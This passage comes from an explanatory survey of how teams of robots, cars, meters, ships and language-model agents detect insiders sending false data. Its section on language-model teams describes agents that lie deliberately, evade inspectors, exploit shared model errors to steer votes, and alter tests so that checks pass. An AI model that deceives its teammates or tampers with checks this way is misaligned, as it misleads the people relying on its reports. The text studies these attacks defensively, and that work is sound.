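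As with the two cars that disagree about the lane, a missed sighting does not always identify the culprit. The planner can stop both robots and send a third to look, which is much easier in a warehouse than on a public road. It has to act quickly, though, because a sighting that arrives after the robot has entered the forbidden area may help an investigation but will not prevent a collision. Haeberlen and Phan (2025) point out that classic methods for tolerating faulty computers assume that the machines interact only through messages, whereas robots can also block or hit each other.

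Sightings also verify only a robot's location, so an insider can follow its route exactly, pass every check, and still send false thermometer readings.

### Radio fingerprints

Robots that rely on one another's reports need to know how many separate robots are reporting, because a Sybil attack can give one robot any number of votes. In *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*, Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017) detect such attacks by measuring the direction from which each signal arrives.

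Radio waves reach a receiver along a direct path and by bouncing off walls and furniture. Plotting the received power against direction gives a pattern with a peak for each path, which the researchers call a spatial fingerprint. Two robots in different places normally produce different fingerprints. If one robot sends messages under seven names, all seven have nearly the same fingerprint, whatever positions they claim. If the sender changes its transmission power, the whole pattern gets stronger or weaker, but the peaks don't move.

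Measuring a signal's direction usually takes a large array of antennas, which a small drone cannot carry. Gil and colleagues gave each drone two antennas 20 centimetres apart and had it spin on the spot. As it turns, it measures the signal from many positions, and software combines the measurements as if they came from a large array. One spin records the fingerprints of all the robots in range. The drone then gives each sender a confidence score between 0 and 1, which falls towards 0 when another sender has a matching fingerprint. The drone treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of a false identity.

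The researchers tested this with drones and ten ground robots in a room with walls and obstacles. They compared it with a simpler method that looks only at signal strength. Each cell gives the share of false identities detected, then the share of genuine robots wrongly flagged:

| Attacker | Fingerprints | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% / 3.0% | 81.5% / 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% / 6.1% | 85.2% / 6.1% |
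| Changing its power | 100% / 3.0% | 74.1% / 27.3% |

These percentages match one or two mistakes in tests that each had 27 false identities and 33 genuine robots. If the tests were that small, a measured false-positive rate of 3 per cent is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 per cent. The advantage over signal strength is clearest when the attacker changes its transmission power, because it can then make each false identity look like a separate robot at a different distance.

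The same experiments also measured the effect on the drones' work, which studies of detectors often leave out. In one test, two drones had to position themselves close to the ground robots they served. False identities drew them an average of 3.8 metres away from the best positions when they had no defence. With fingerprints, the error was 2 centimetres. In another, a drone delivered parcels from a depot to each robot that requested one. Its average flight was:

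| Method | Flight |
|---|---|
| Serve every request | 41.8 m |
| Filter by signal strength | 20.9 m |
| Filter by fingerprint | 12.1 m |
| Know in advance which requests are false | 10.9 m |

The fingerprint method works better when walls reflect the signals. In a chamber that absorbs reflections, the drone could not tell an honest robot from an attacker unless their directions differed by about 3 degrees. Adding a single metal reflector let the drone tell them apart, and in an ordinary room it could do so even when they were exactly in line. An open field, with few surfaces to reflect signals, would be more like the chamber than the room.

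Other researchers have tried to make the method work with simpler hardware or combine it with further defences. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) describes robots with only one antenna. They carry small tags that reflect an incoming signal in turn, creating extra paths for the robot to compare. *Spoof Resilient Coordination in Distributed and Robust Robotic Networks* combines fingerprints, which limit how many identities an attacker can use, with an agreement rule that limits each identity's influence by ignoring extreme values. Because radio noise causes some mistakes, such guarantees hold only with a certain probability, as *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) notes.

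A radio fingerprint stops one radio from being counted as seven sources, but it does not show whether a message is true. Three attackers with separate radios in different places would all pass the check.

### Making robots pay for false reports

A robot swarm is a large team of simple robots with no central controller. Its size protects it when some robots break down, but *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* warns that this redundancy may not protect it against robots that disrupt the others' behaviour. Researchers call such robots Byzantine, whether they are malicious or only faulty.

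*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a swarm whose robots wander over a floor of black and white tiles and estimate what fraction is white. The robots send their estimates to a program on a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of and no single robot can alter. Each estimate requires a deposit of tokens. A robot earns tokens if its estimate is close to the swarm's shared estimate, and otherwise gets no reward. A robot that keeps sending outliers eventually runs out of tokens and cannot send any more estimates. According to the researchers' summary on Robohub (2023), the method neutralised harmful robots without human help in experiments with both real and simulated robots.

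Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, later tested the same rule in simulated swarms that new robots could join. The true share of white tiles was 25 per cent, and the program accepted an estimate if it was within 10 percentage points of the shared mean. When the researchers started with eight robots and, every two minutes, added one that always reported zero, the swarm still found the right answer. When half the original robots reported zero and only honest robots joined afterwards, the swarm failed, because the false reports had already pulled the mean towards zero and the program rejected the newcomers' honest estimates as outliers.

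A careful liar does not need to start with such an advantage. The program's rules are public, so it can read the threshold and always report 9 points below the current mean. It then earns tokens while pulling the estimate down. In a simplified case, where every honest robot reports exactly 25 per cent and f of n robots lie in this way, the mean settles at

25 − 9f / (n − f) per cent

With one liar among eight robots, the mean is 23.7 per cent, and with four it is 16 per cent. With five, the formula gives 10 per cent, 15 points below the honest estimates. The program then starts rejecting the honest robots, and the liars can drag the estimate to zero. With real robots, the program can start rejecting honest ones when there are fewer liars, because the robots' estimates vary. In Zakir and colleagues' arena, the white tiles were clustered in two corners, so an honest robot that had seen mostly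 one colour could look like a liar.

As with any trust score, a robot can also earn tokens honestly and then misuse them. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) tested this in swarms that train a shared model. The attackers collected tokens by sending good contributions, then used the tokens to manipulate the model. They consistently gained more tokens than the honest robots, especially when there were three or more attackers. The honest robots began to lose tokens, so fewer of them could take part.

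### Letting the swarm vote

Zakir and colleagues replace the public threshold with a vote. Each robot privately decides which others look suspicious and submits a list, and the swarm removes any robot on at least half of the lists. Attackers can no longer read the exact rule they need to evade. To limit Sybil attacks, the swarm admits new robots only when it removes old ones. A newcomer must also contribute a set number of valid estimates before it can vote.

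When this probation required ten valid estimates instead of one, the swarm removed fewer honest robots by mistake and caught at least as many liars. But when the swarm started with liars that stayed just inside the old threshold, about a third of its members were still dishonest even with the vote. These liars looked much like honest robots whose part of the floor had fewer white tiles.

Dishonest robots can also vote, and in the experiments they named the honest robots whose estimates were closest to the mean. If dishonest robots made up half the voters, they could remove every honest robot by voting together. Probation delays this but does not prevent it, since a dishonest robot can send ten good estimates and then vote dishonestly.

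The researchers also demonstrated the system with real robots in a one-metre-square arena. The demonstration is mainly evidence that small robots can run the voting software and exchange the records over short-range radio. The comparisons between the rules come from simulation.

Floor tiles are also easy to vote on, because every robot can measure the same quantity and it does not change. If only one robot had found a dangerous tile, the others would outvote it, as they would a lone thermometer next to a forest fire.

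### Small cars that measure one another

In *VCIDS*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2018) built three scaled-down autonomous cars that check one another's motion in two stages. Each car measures its own position with wheel sensors, a motion sensor and an indoor positioning system, and uses two lidars to detect the cars around it.

The car first predicts where it should be now from its own last position, speed and steering angle. It then assumes in turn that each position sensor is the reliable one, works out how well the other data fit, and keeps the most likely explanation. This can also reveal a fault in the motors or steering, because the car will not have moved as commanded.

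This stage fails if an attacker shifts every sensor's readings by the same amount, because the readings still agree. So in the next stage, the other cars measure the car's position with their lidars and send it the results. The car treats these as readings from additional sensors and repeats the comparison.

Two of the cars drove round a two-lane track at 6 centimetres a second while the third stood at the roadside. The researchers tried four attacks:

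| Attack | Car's own data | With neighbours' data |
|---|---|---|
| False wheel-sensor readings and a jammed wheel | Detected | Detected |
| False lidar readings | Missed | Detected |
| All of one car's sensor data falsified consistently | Missed | Detected |
| False observations from a roadside transmitter | Missed | Detected |

Guo and colleagues also measured errors over six experiments for the attack that both versions could detect. Using the neighbours' data slightly raised the false-positive rate and lowered the share of missed attacks, and all rates stayed below 4 per cent. The additional stage made detection a little slower.

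The last attack in the table resembles the false warning at the bend, but it is easier to expose. The transmitter sent a false position for the receiving car, which could check the claim against its own sensors. The receiver could not have checked a false report about another object if that object was hidden from every honest car.

Guo and colleagues also assume that the detector and the radio link are free of attacks. Under this assumption, malware could falsify a car's sensor readings but could not stop the car from running the check or reporting the result honestly. A full insider would control the detector and the radio link as well. Every car must also have at least one neighbour with a working lidar and a reliable position. The indoor positioning system tracks the cars very precisely, which makes a reliable position much easier to get than it would be with satellite positioning between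 tall buildings.

### Faulty members in teams of language models

Robots can see their neighbours' positions, and every robot can measure the floor. But when a language-model agent claims that a report contains a certain figure, the other agents may never have opened the report. They can judge whether the figure is plausible, but a skilled liar will choose a plausible figure.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), by Huang and colleagues, measures how much damage a faulty agent does to a team. The researchers planted mistakes in agents' responses in six existing multi-agent systems and tested the systems on four kinds of task. They grouped the systems by who passes messages to whom. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a team of equals, messages go in both directions. In a hierarchy, one agent directs others, who also talk to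 each other.

Hierarchies lost the least performance, 5.5 per cent, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent for the other two structures. A plausible reason is that agents below the top of a hierarchy can compare their work before passing it on, while in a chain the next agent builds on an early mistake.

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies for faulty agents. Challenger lets each agent dispute the others' output, and Inspector adds an agent that reviews and corrects messages. At best, these recovered 96.4 per cent of the errors. This is encouraging for agents that err by accident, since a careful reader can often spot their mistakes. It is weaker evidence about agents that deceive deliberately, since they would avoid mistakes that an inspector is likely to notice. The figures also measure the quality of the finished work, not how often a team would correctly identify the faulty agent.

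G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, two detectors from 2025, try to find that member directly. They treat a team as a network of agents joined by messages and look for agents whose behaviour stands out. BlindGuard does this without training on examples of attacks. Looking for outliers works when most agents are right. If four agents have accepted a false figure and the fifth has read the original report, the fifth stands out, like the honest car in the TrustFlip attack.

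### Why five agents may be worth little more than one

An operator can easily add agents to a team by running the same model five times, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, gives a reason to expect little benefit from this. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that two different models both got wrong and counted how often the models had chosen the same wrong answer.

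If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, two models that both get it wrong will choose the same answer a third of the time by chance. A higher rate means that their errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues found such a correlation, and it was substantially stronger between models that shared a developer or base architecture. It was also stronger between more accurate models. An operator who picks the best available models for a team may therefore also pick models that tend to make the same mistakes.

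The researchers acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may have good reason to prefer them. A majority vote still goes wrong whenever enough agents choose the same wrong answer, whatever their reason for choosing it.

Agents that make the same mistakes can make a vote much less reliable. Suppose that three agents answer a question with one right and three wrong options, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If mistaken agents choose among the wrong options at random, a wrong answer wins a majority about 1 per cent of the time, because two mistaken agents often choose different options. If they always choose the same wrong option, this rises to 2.8 per cent.

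An insider can exploit mistakes that honest agents share. Suppose one of the three agents is malicious and the two honest ones are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, as before. If the malicious agent picks a wrong option at random and the honest agents' mistakes are also random, a wrong answer wins about 7 per cent of the time. But if the honest agents always give the same wrong answer when they err, and the malicious agent gives it too, that answer wins whenever either honest agent is wrong, which is 19 per cent of the time. The malicious agent can find that answer by asking a copy of the same model the question beforehand.

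Using different models reduces this problem, but not if they all depend on one source. If one agent searches the web and four others work from its summary, a unanimous vote still rests on one observation, just as a hazard warning does when other cars only repeat it.

### A vote or a check

Alternatively, an agent can look at something the suspect did not write. It can often check a log kept by a tool or an outside service, the original document, or the result of running a tool again.

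| Claim | What colleagues can judge from the message | Separate evidence | How a liar could still interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All the tests passed" | Whether the code looks right | Run the tests again | Change the tests |
| "The contract allows it" | Whether such a clause is likely | Read the contract | Supply an altered copy |
| "I sent the payment" | Whether the agent was supposed to | The bank's record | Alter it, if the agent can write to it |

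Such a check can settle a dispute without an honest majority. If four agents say that the tests passed but a fifth reruns them and sees a failure, the team can run them again, whereas in a vote the fifth agent would lose. The check is similar to the sightings in the warehouse, where the planner asks the robots whether they saw a colleague at a certain place and time, not whether it seems trustworthy.

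The checking agent must collect its evidence independently of the suspect, because a log supplied by the suspect is just another message to judge. It also needs a copy of the tests made before the suspect could edit them. An agent that runs on the same model as the suspect can still do the checking, because a test's result does not depend on which model started it, although two copies of one model may misread the result in the same way.

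Some claims are harder to check. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, repeating a payment would send the money twice, and rerunning a long calculation may take as much computation as the first run. A team can limit the work by checking a random sample of claims, provided its members cannot predict the sample. If it checks one claim in five, an agent that lies once has an 80 per cent chance of escaping detection, while one that lies ten times has about an 11 per cent chance. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch an agent that lies often, but an irreversible action needs its own check beforehand.

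## Evidence from systems in use

The record of a real attack can show that someone sent false data, what harm it did and how it was discovered, but not how many other false readings went undetected, because operators can't record what they never notice. Known cases also over-represent destructive attackers, since a sewage spill prompts an investigation while an electricity meter that reads 5 per cent low may go unnoticed for years. Two of the best-known examples, a sewage system and ships at sea, involve unsigned messages, so they are better evidence about cross-checks than about credentials.

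### A sewage system in Queensland

Early in 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the control room. A small computer at each of the shire's 142 pumping stations controlled the pumps and exchanged radio messages with a central computer. Abrams and Weiss describe in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* how investigators traced the faults to Vitek Boden. He had supervised the system's installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. The council turned him down for a job the following month.

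Boden no longer had authorised access, but he had a laptop with the contractor's configuration software, a two-way radio tuned to the system's frequencies, and a pumping-station computer stolen from Hunter Watertech. He drove around the district and used the stolen computer to pose as a pumping station, which only required giving the computer that station's number. He then changed settings at other stations so that their pumps didn't run, and disabled alarms that would have alerted the control room.

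Abrams and Weiss call Boden the "ultimate insider" because he knew the system so well. But he held no cryptographic credential, and the system had no cyber security defences. The case shows that someone with genuine equipment and a grudge may send false data, but it doesn't show that such data can get past a signature check. If each station had signed its messages with its own key, the stolen computer could at most have signed as itself, not as the stations whose numbers Boden used.

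The council noticed the faults quickly but misjudged their cause for weeks. The faults began in late January, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The council suspected the newly installed system, and the contractor reinstalled it and checked it thoroughly, but the faults continued. Nobody had logged the radio traffic, so the engineers couldn't see which messages were causing the trouble. They began recording the traffic in early February.

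A Hunter Watertech employee, Mr Yager, noticed that the harmful messages seemed to come from station 14. He went there, found the station working properly with no sign of tampering, and changed its number to 3. From then on, any message from "station 14" had to be false, whatever it contained. This worked because the intruder did not know about the change, just as a secret watermark works because a sensor sending false readings has no access to it. On 16 March Yager exchanged messages with the false station and briefly blocked it, but the intruder shut Yager's computer out of the network for a short time and switched to the number 1.

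Detecting the attack did not prevent the worst damage. On 26 March, ten days after the engineers confirmed that a person was causing the faults, a station overflowed and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. The central computer could no longer control the system properly, and field workers were operating pumps by hand. Idaho National Laboratory puts the cost at 176,000 Australian dollars for the council and more than 500,000 for the contractor.

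Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April, about an hour after someone disabled alarms at four stations. Abrams and Weiss give two accounts of the arrest. In one, an officer happened to stop him for a traffic violation, and in the other, he was already under surveillance. The stolen laptop in the car was set to identify itself as station 4, the number the intruder had used that evening. The times the laptop was switched on and off also fitted the attacks in Yager's log. Boden had no control over that log, so the match was a cross-check between two separate records. Computerwoche also mentions a handmade cable, worth 25 Australian dollars, which showed he had the technical ability to attack the system.

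At his trial, Boden argued that some of the messages could have come from a malfunction or from mistakes by council staff. He pointed to three identical sets of messages sent on one day from addresses 000, 099 and 004. The prosecution blamed him only for the set from 004. An engineer testified that people trying to repair the damage had probably generated the others. Because the sets were identical, the court could not use their content to tell the attacker from the repair crew and had to rely on other evidence.

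According to the case history in Queensland Judgments (2002), Boden was convicted on 30 counts, including 27 of misusing a computer, and sentenced to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss write that his appeal failed in March 2002, but the case history records that on 10 May the appeal court set aside six convictions and left the sentence unchanged.

### What a separate gauge would have shown

Abrams and Weiss discuss logging, authentication and staff training, but not independent sensors. If each station had also had a gauge that reported the sewage level over a separate telephone line, the readings would have exposed a station that raised no alarm while its tank was filling. The line would have to be separate because Boden could suppress alarms that passed through the station's own computer.

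Such a gauge would probably have limited the spill. The system treated 35 million litres a day, or about 250,000 litres per station. Even a station with ten times that flow would take nearly eight hours to spill 800,000 litres, so a reading every few minutes would have given crews plenty of warning.

Cross-checking sensors would have done less to reveal that someone was attacking the system. The engineers already knew that pumps were stopping, and a broken pump could equally explain a full tank. The evidence for an attack was that a station in good order was apparently sending harmful messages. Yager needed the radio log to identify the station and a visit to rule out a fault there.

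### Electricity meters behind one transformer

Many smart electricity meters authenticate their readings, so the utility knows which meter sent each one, but the reading is still wrong if someone has reprogrammed the meter or used a strong magnet to disturb its sensor. In 2012 the journalist Brian Krebs reported on an FBI bulletin about a utility in Puerto Rico. The FBI believed that employees of the utility and former employees of the meter manufacturer had altered meters for cash. Its estimate that the losses could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year did not come from a measured energy balance. The case shows that people trusted to maintain meters may also tamper with them.

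A utility can look for such meters by installing another one at the transformer that supplies a group of homes. Suppose the homes report a total of 40 kWh for a day, the transformer's meter records 52, and the utility expects to lose 3 in the cables. The missing energy is

52 − 40 − 3 = 9 kWh

This reveals a discrepancy but not its source, as when two cars give conflicting reports about the lane. One home may have under-reported by 9 kWh, or three homes by 3 kWh each, or someone may have connected an unmetered cable to the line.

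The apparent loss may come from a records error rather than theft. If a home that uses 9 kWh is connected to this transformer but listed under the next one, 9 kWh will appear to be missing here, and the homes listed under the next transformer will appear to use 9 kWh more than it supplied. A utility that finds a matching surplus nearby should correct its records before it accuses a customer.

The estimate of cable losses can also be wrong. These losses grow roughly with the square of the current, so if demand doubled throughout a cold day, they would rise from 3 to about 12 kWh. A utility that still expected 3 kWh would find about 9 kWh missing even if every meter was accurate. Uncertainty about losses also makes small thefts hard to detect. If the true loss could be anywhere from 2 to 4 kWh, the balance can't reliably reveal a home that under-reports by 1 kWh.

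Readings taken every hour can sometimes identify the meter. Suppose two homes share a transformer, and the utility has already subtracted the cable losses:

| Hour | Home A reports | Home B reports | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 kWh | 6.0 kWh | 1.0 kWh |
| 2 | 5.0 kWh | 3.0 kWh | 2.5 kWh |
| 3 | 1.0 kWh | 4.0 kWh | 0.5 kWh |

The missing amount is always half of what home A reports and has no such relation to home B. The likely explanation is that A's meter records only two-thirds of the energy it supplies. For more homes, let r₁(t), r₂(t) and so on be their reports in hour t. The missing energy is then

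m(t) = k₁r₁(t) + k₂r₂(t) + …

where k is zero for an honest meter and positive for one that under-reports by a fixed proportion. With 20 homes, the utility needs at least 20 hourly readings to find the 20 values of k, and more to average out errors. The homes' patterns of use must also differ enough to tell them apart.

This method fails if a thief bypasses the meter, for example by running a heater from a separate cable. The missing energy then follows the heater's use and may be unrelated to the home's reports. An attacker who controls two meters can also hide the theft by lowering one reading by 9 kWh and raising a neighbour's by the same amount. The total stays the same, so the false readings pass the balance check, just as false readings that fit a power grid's model pass the grid's check. But the neighbour may notice the higher bill and complain, which would provide evidence outside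 the attacker's control.

### Ship positions and satellite images

Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions. These broadcasts carry no signature or other credential, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can report a ship that doesn't exist. Finding a false position in AIS therefore supports the case for cross-checking, but it doesn't show which false reports could pass a signature check.

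Satellite images are an independent source because the ship cannot edit them. Radar satellites can detect metal hulls at night and through cloud. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with AIS records and found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. For transport and energy vessels, 21 to 30 per cent of activity was missing.

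These figures count ships whose broadcasts are missing, and most of those ships may not be involved in deception. Some may not be legally required to carry AIS, and receivers miss broadcasts in crowded waters. Shared perception has the same ambiguity, since an object missing from an agent's data may have been deliberately removed or never detected.

Satellite images can also reveal false ship positions. In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst working with SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, identified false AIS tracks for about 100 warships, and satellite images showed empty sea at some of the broadcast positions. A broadcast from a position where there is no ship is stronger evidence of deception than a missing broadcast, because accidental faults rarely produce a plausible track for a ship that is somewhere else.

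The comparison still requires accurate timing. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 370 metres a minute. If the nearest broadcast came ten minutes before the image, the ship could be 3.7 kilometres from its reported position, and an analyst might match the broadcast to the wrong ship. A satellite also passes over any one place only occasionally, so a ship can send false positions between passes. An investigator studying months of fishing can accept this delay, but it is too long for a driver approaching a bend.

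### How a car would report a suspect

Connected cars do sign their messages. The reporting specification that ETSI published in January 2026 sets out what a car can do with a signed message it believes to be false:

1. The car runs its checks on incoming messages, using its map and its own sensors where necessary. It combines the results to decide whether a message is suspicious.
2. It decides whether to file a report. ETSI leaves this choice to the manufacturer, because cars have limited processing time, storage and network access.
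3. It collects the evidence, which includes the suspicious messages, the sender's certificate, the checks that failed and any other data the checks require.
4. It signs the report with the key for its current pseudonym and encrypts it so that only the misbehaviour authority can read it.
5. It uploads the report when it has a connection. This could be through a roadside unit, a mobile network, the owner's Wi-Fi or a garage's diagnostic equipment.
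6. The authority investigates and chooses a response, such as revoking the suspect's certificate.

An optional stage before the authority receives the report could let a manufacturer look for faults in its own fleet, or mix reports from several cars to protect the reporters' privacy.

The procedure does not immediately help the driver at the bend. The car might not send a report until it is parked at home, and ETSI does not expect the car to wait for a verdict. The specification does not cover how the car itself should react to a suspicious warning.

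ETSI also assumes that cars check their own outgoing messages. A car with a faulty satellite receiver might then detect that its positions are implausible and stop sending them before others report it. This would put fewer honest cars under suspicion, but it would not stop an insider, who can switch off the check.

ETSI requires reports to be both signed and encrypted, but its upload protocol also allows them to be sent as plain data. An authority that accepted plain-data reports would have no signature for tracing a false accusation to its source.

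### Five groups of checks

ETSI sorts checks into five classes according to what the suspicious message conflicts with. The class determines which evidence a report must contain.

| Class | The message conflicts with | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on its own values | Impossibly high speed | The message |
| 2 | Earlier messages of the same type from that sender | Change of position that does not fit the speed | At least two messages |
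| 3 | A map or other local knowledge | Stopped vehicle at an implausible place on the map | The message and possibly the map data |
| 4 | The receiver's own sensors | Radar places the car somewhere else | The message and possibly the sensor readings |
| 5 | Other types of message from that sender, or messages from other senders | Two cars claim the same space | At least two messages |

ETSI wants the authority to be able to verify each observation independently. This is easiest in the first two classes, where the suspect's signed messages contain the contradiction. In the fourth class, the authority has to trust the accuser's sensor readings. In the fifth, two signed messages can prove that two cars claimed the same space, but not which car was wrong.

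The specification's annex gives example checks for a stopped-vehicle warning. If the sender claims to be the stopped vehicle, its CAMs should show a speed of zero. The position should also be plausible on the map. A more general check compares the reported position with the sender's position in a CAM from the second before the warning, and flags a distance of more than 100 metres.

A car driving past the bend at 20 m/s is within 100 metres of the chosen spot for about ten seconds, and a false warning sent during that time can pass the distance check. For breakdowns and crashes, ETSI adds checks on the speed, heading and recent path of other cars, but the annex does not set thresholds for them.

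Invented traffic jams are easier to expose because a real jam involves other vehicles. When a car reports a sudden drop in speed, the CAMs of cars within 100 metres behind it in the same lane contradict the report if they show speeds above 30 km/h. A similar check for slow traffic uses an example threshold of 80 km/h. ETSI also suggests treating a traffic jam between midnight and 6 a.m. as unlikely on an ordinary road, though this rule would raise a false alarm if an accident caused a jam at night.

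All these comparisons use messages that the cars already broadcast. Researchers have also proposed that several cars confirm an event cryptographically before others act on it. According to ETSI, the methods of this kind that it reviewed are incompatible with the current DENM standard and cause delays because the cars have to exchange several rounds of messages. Collecting signed endorsements would therefore require changes to the messages as well as new receiver software.

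### Which messages a report can cover

The specification has separate modules for reports about CAMs, DENMs and American BSMs, and another for problems that a car can't link to one application. It has none for Collective Perception Messages. A car can therefore file a standard report that a sender lied about its own position or announced a false hazard, but the specification lists no checks for objects that a sender fabricates or removes in shared perception data.

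The format can be extended later. Deciding what counts as evidence will be the difficult part. To show that a listed vehicle does not exist, the accuser would have to add its own sensor data or signed lists from other cars that could see the place. If the insider is accused of removing an object from its list, the authority would also need a reliable account of what the insider's sensors could see.

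The American counterpart is SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (J3287, 2024). Like the European specification, it defines a general report format, specifies what reports of particular kinds of misbehaviour should contain, and describes how reporting fits into a wider management system. The two are connected, since the name of ETSI's module for BSMs includes the SAE standard's name. A shared structure could save manufacturers from building two unrelated systems, but it does not make the reports more accurate.

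### From a report to revocation

The authority first has to establish what happened and which car was at fault. ETSI requires that the authority be unable to link a car's short-term pseudonyms to its long-term identity, so ten complaints could come from only a few cars. An annex suggests that investigators could ask other parts of the certificate system to link pseudonyms when a case requires it.

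An authority that decides to act against a car's certificates can use two kinds of list. A certificate revocation list goes to other cars, which can then reject the suspect's messages. A denylist goes to the authorities that issue certificates, so that they stop supplying the suspect with new ones. If the authority uses only a denylist, the suspect can continue to send valid messages until its existing certificates expire, so a malicious car with a week's supply could issue false warnings for up to another week. Revocation lists take effect sooner, but every car has to receive and store them.

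The annex also mentions software updates and inspection of the vehicle. These make more sense for an honest car with a broken sensor, because new certificates would not fix the sensor. But there are no standards for deciding which response fits which fault, as the summary of 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) notes. The paper proposes classifying misbehaviour and making the response proportionate to its severity.

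### From research projects to deployment

In 2021, most results still came from research projects and test sites. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *White Paper on Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021) reviews several of these projects. The European project PRESERVE, which ended in 2015, specified basic checks on position and movement but not how to combine them in a common detection system. SCA, a project led by the French research institute IRT SystemX from 2017 to 2020, tested its in-car checks in simulation, on test benches and on roads. It tested the central authority's methods only in simulation, so it provided no evidence of how an authority would handle real complaints.

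The legal requirements have also developed slowly. Europe's certificate policy of June 2018 gave certification authorities a general duty to monitor and report problems, including misbehaviour, but deferred the requirements for a misbehaviour reporting system to a later release. ETSI's specification of January 2026 still cites the 2018 policy and describes those requirements as deferred. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's 2026 security profile makes plausibility and consistency checks optional, so a car can meet the profile without any means of detecting a false warning.

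Some cars on European roads already send CAMs and DENMs. ETSI's specification defines a common format for cars to report false messages they detect, but it does not name an authority that receives the reports or give any figures on reports or revocations. Running the service would also take much more work than publishing a format, because an operator would have to investigate complaints from many makes of car, decide when the evidence justifies revocation, and hear appeals from drivers whose cars had been wrongly excluded.
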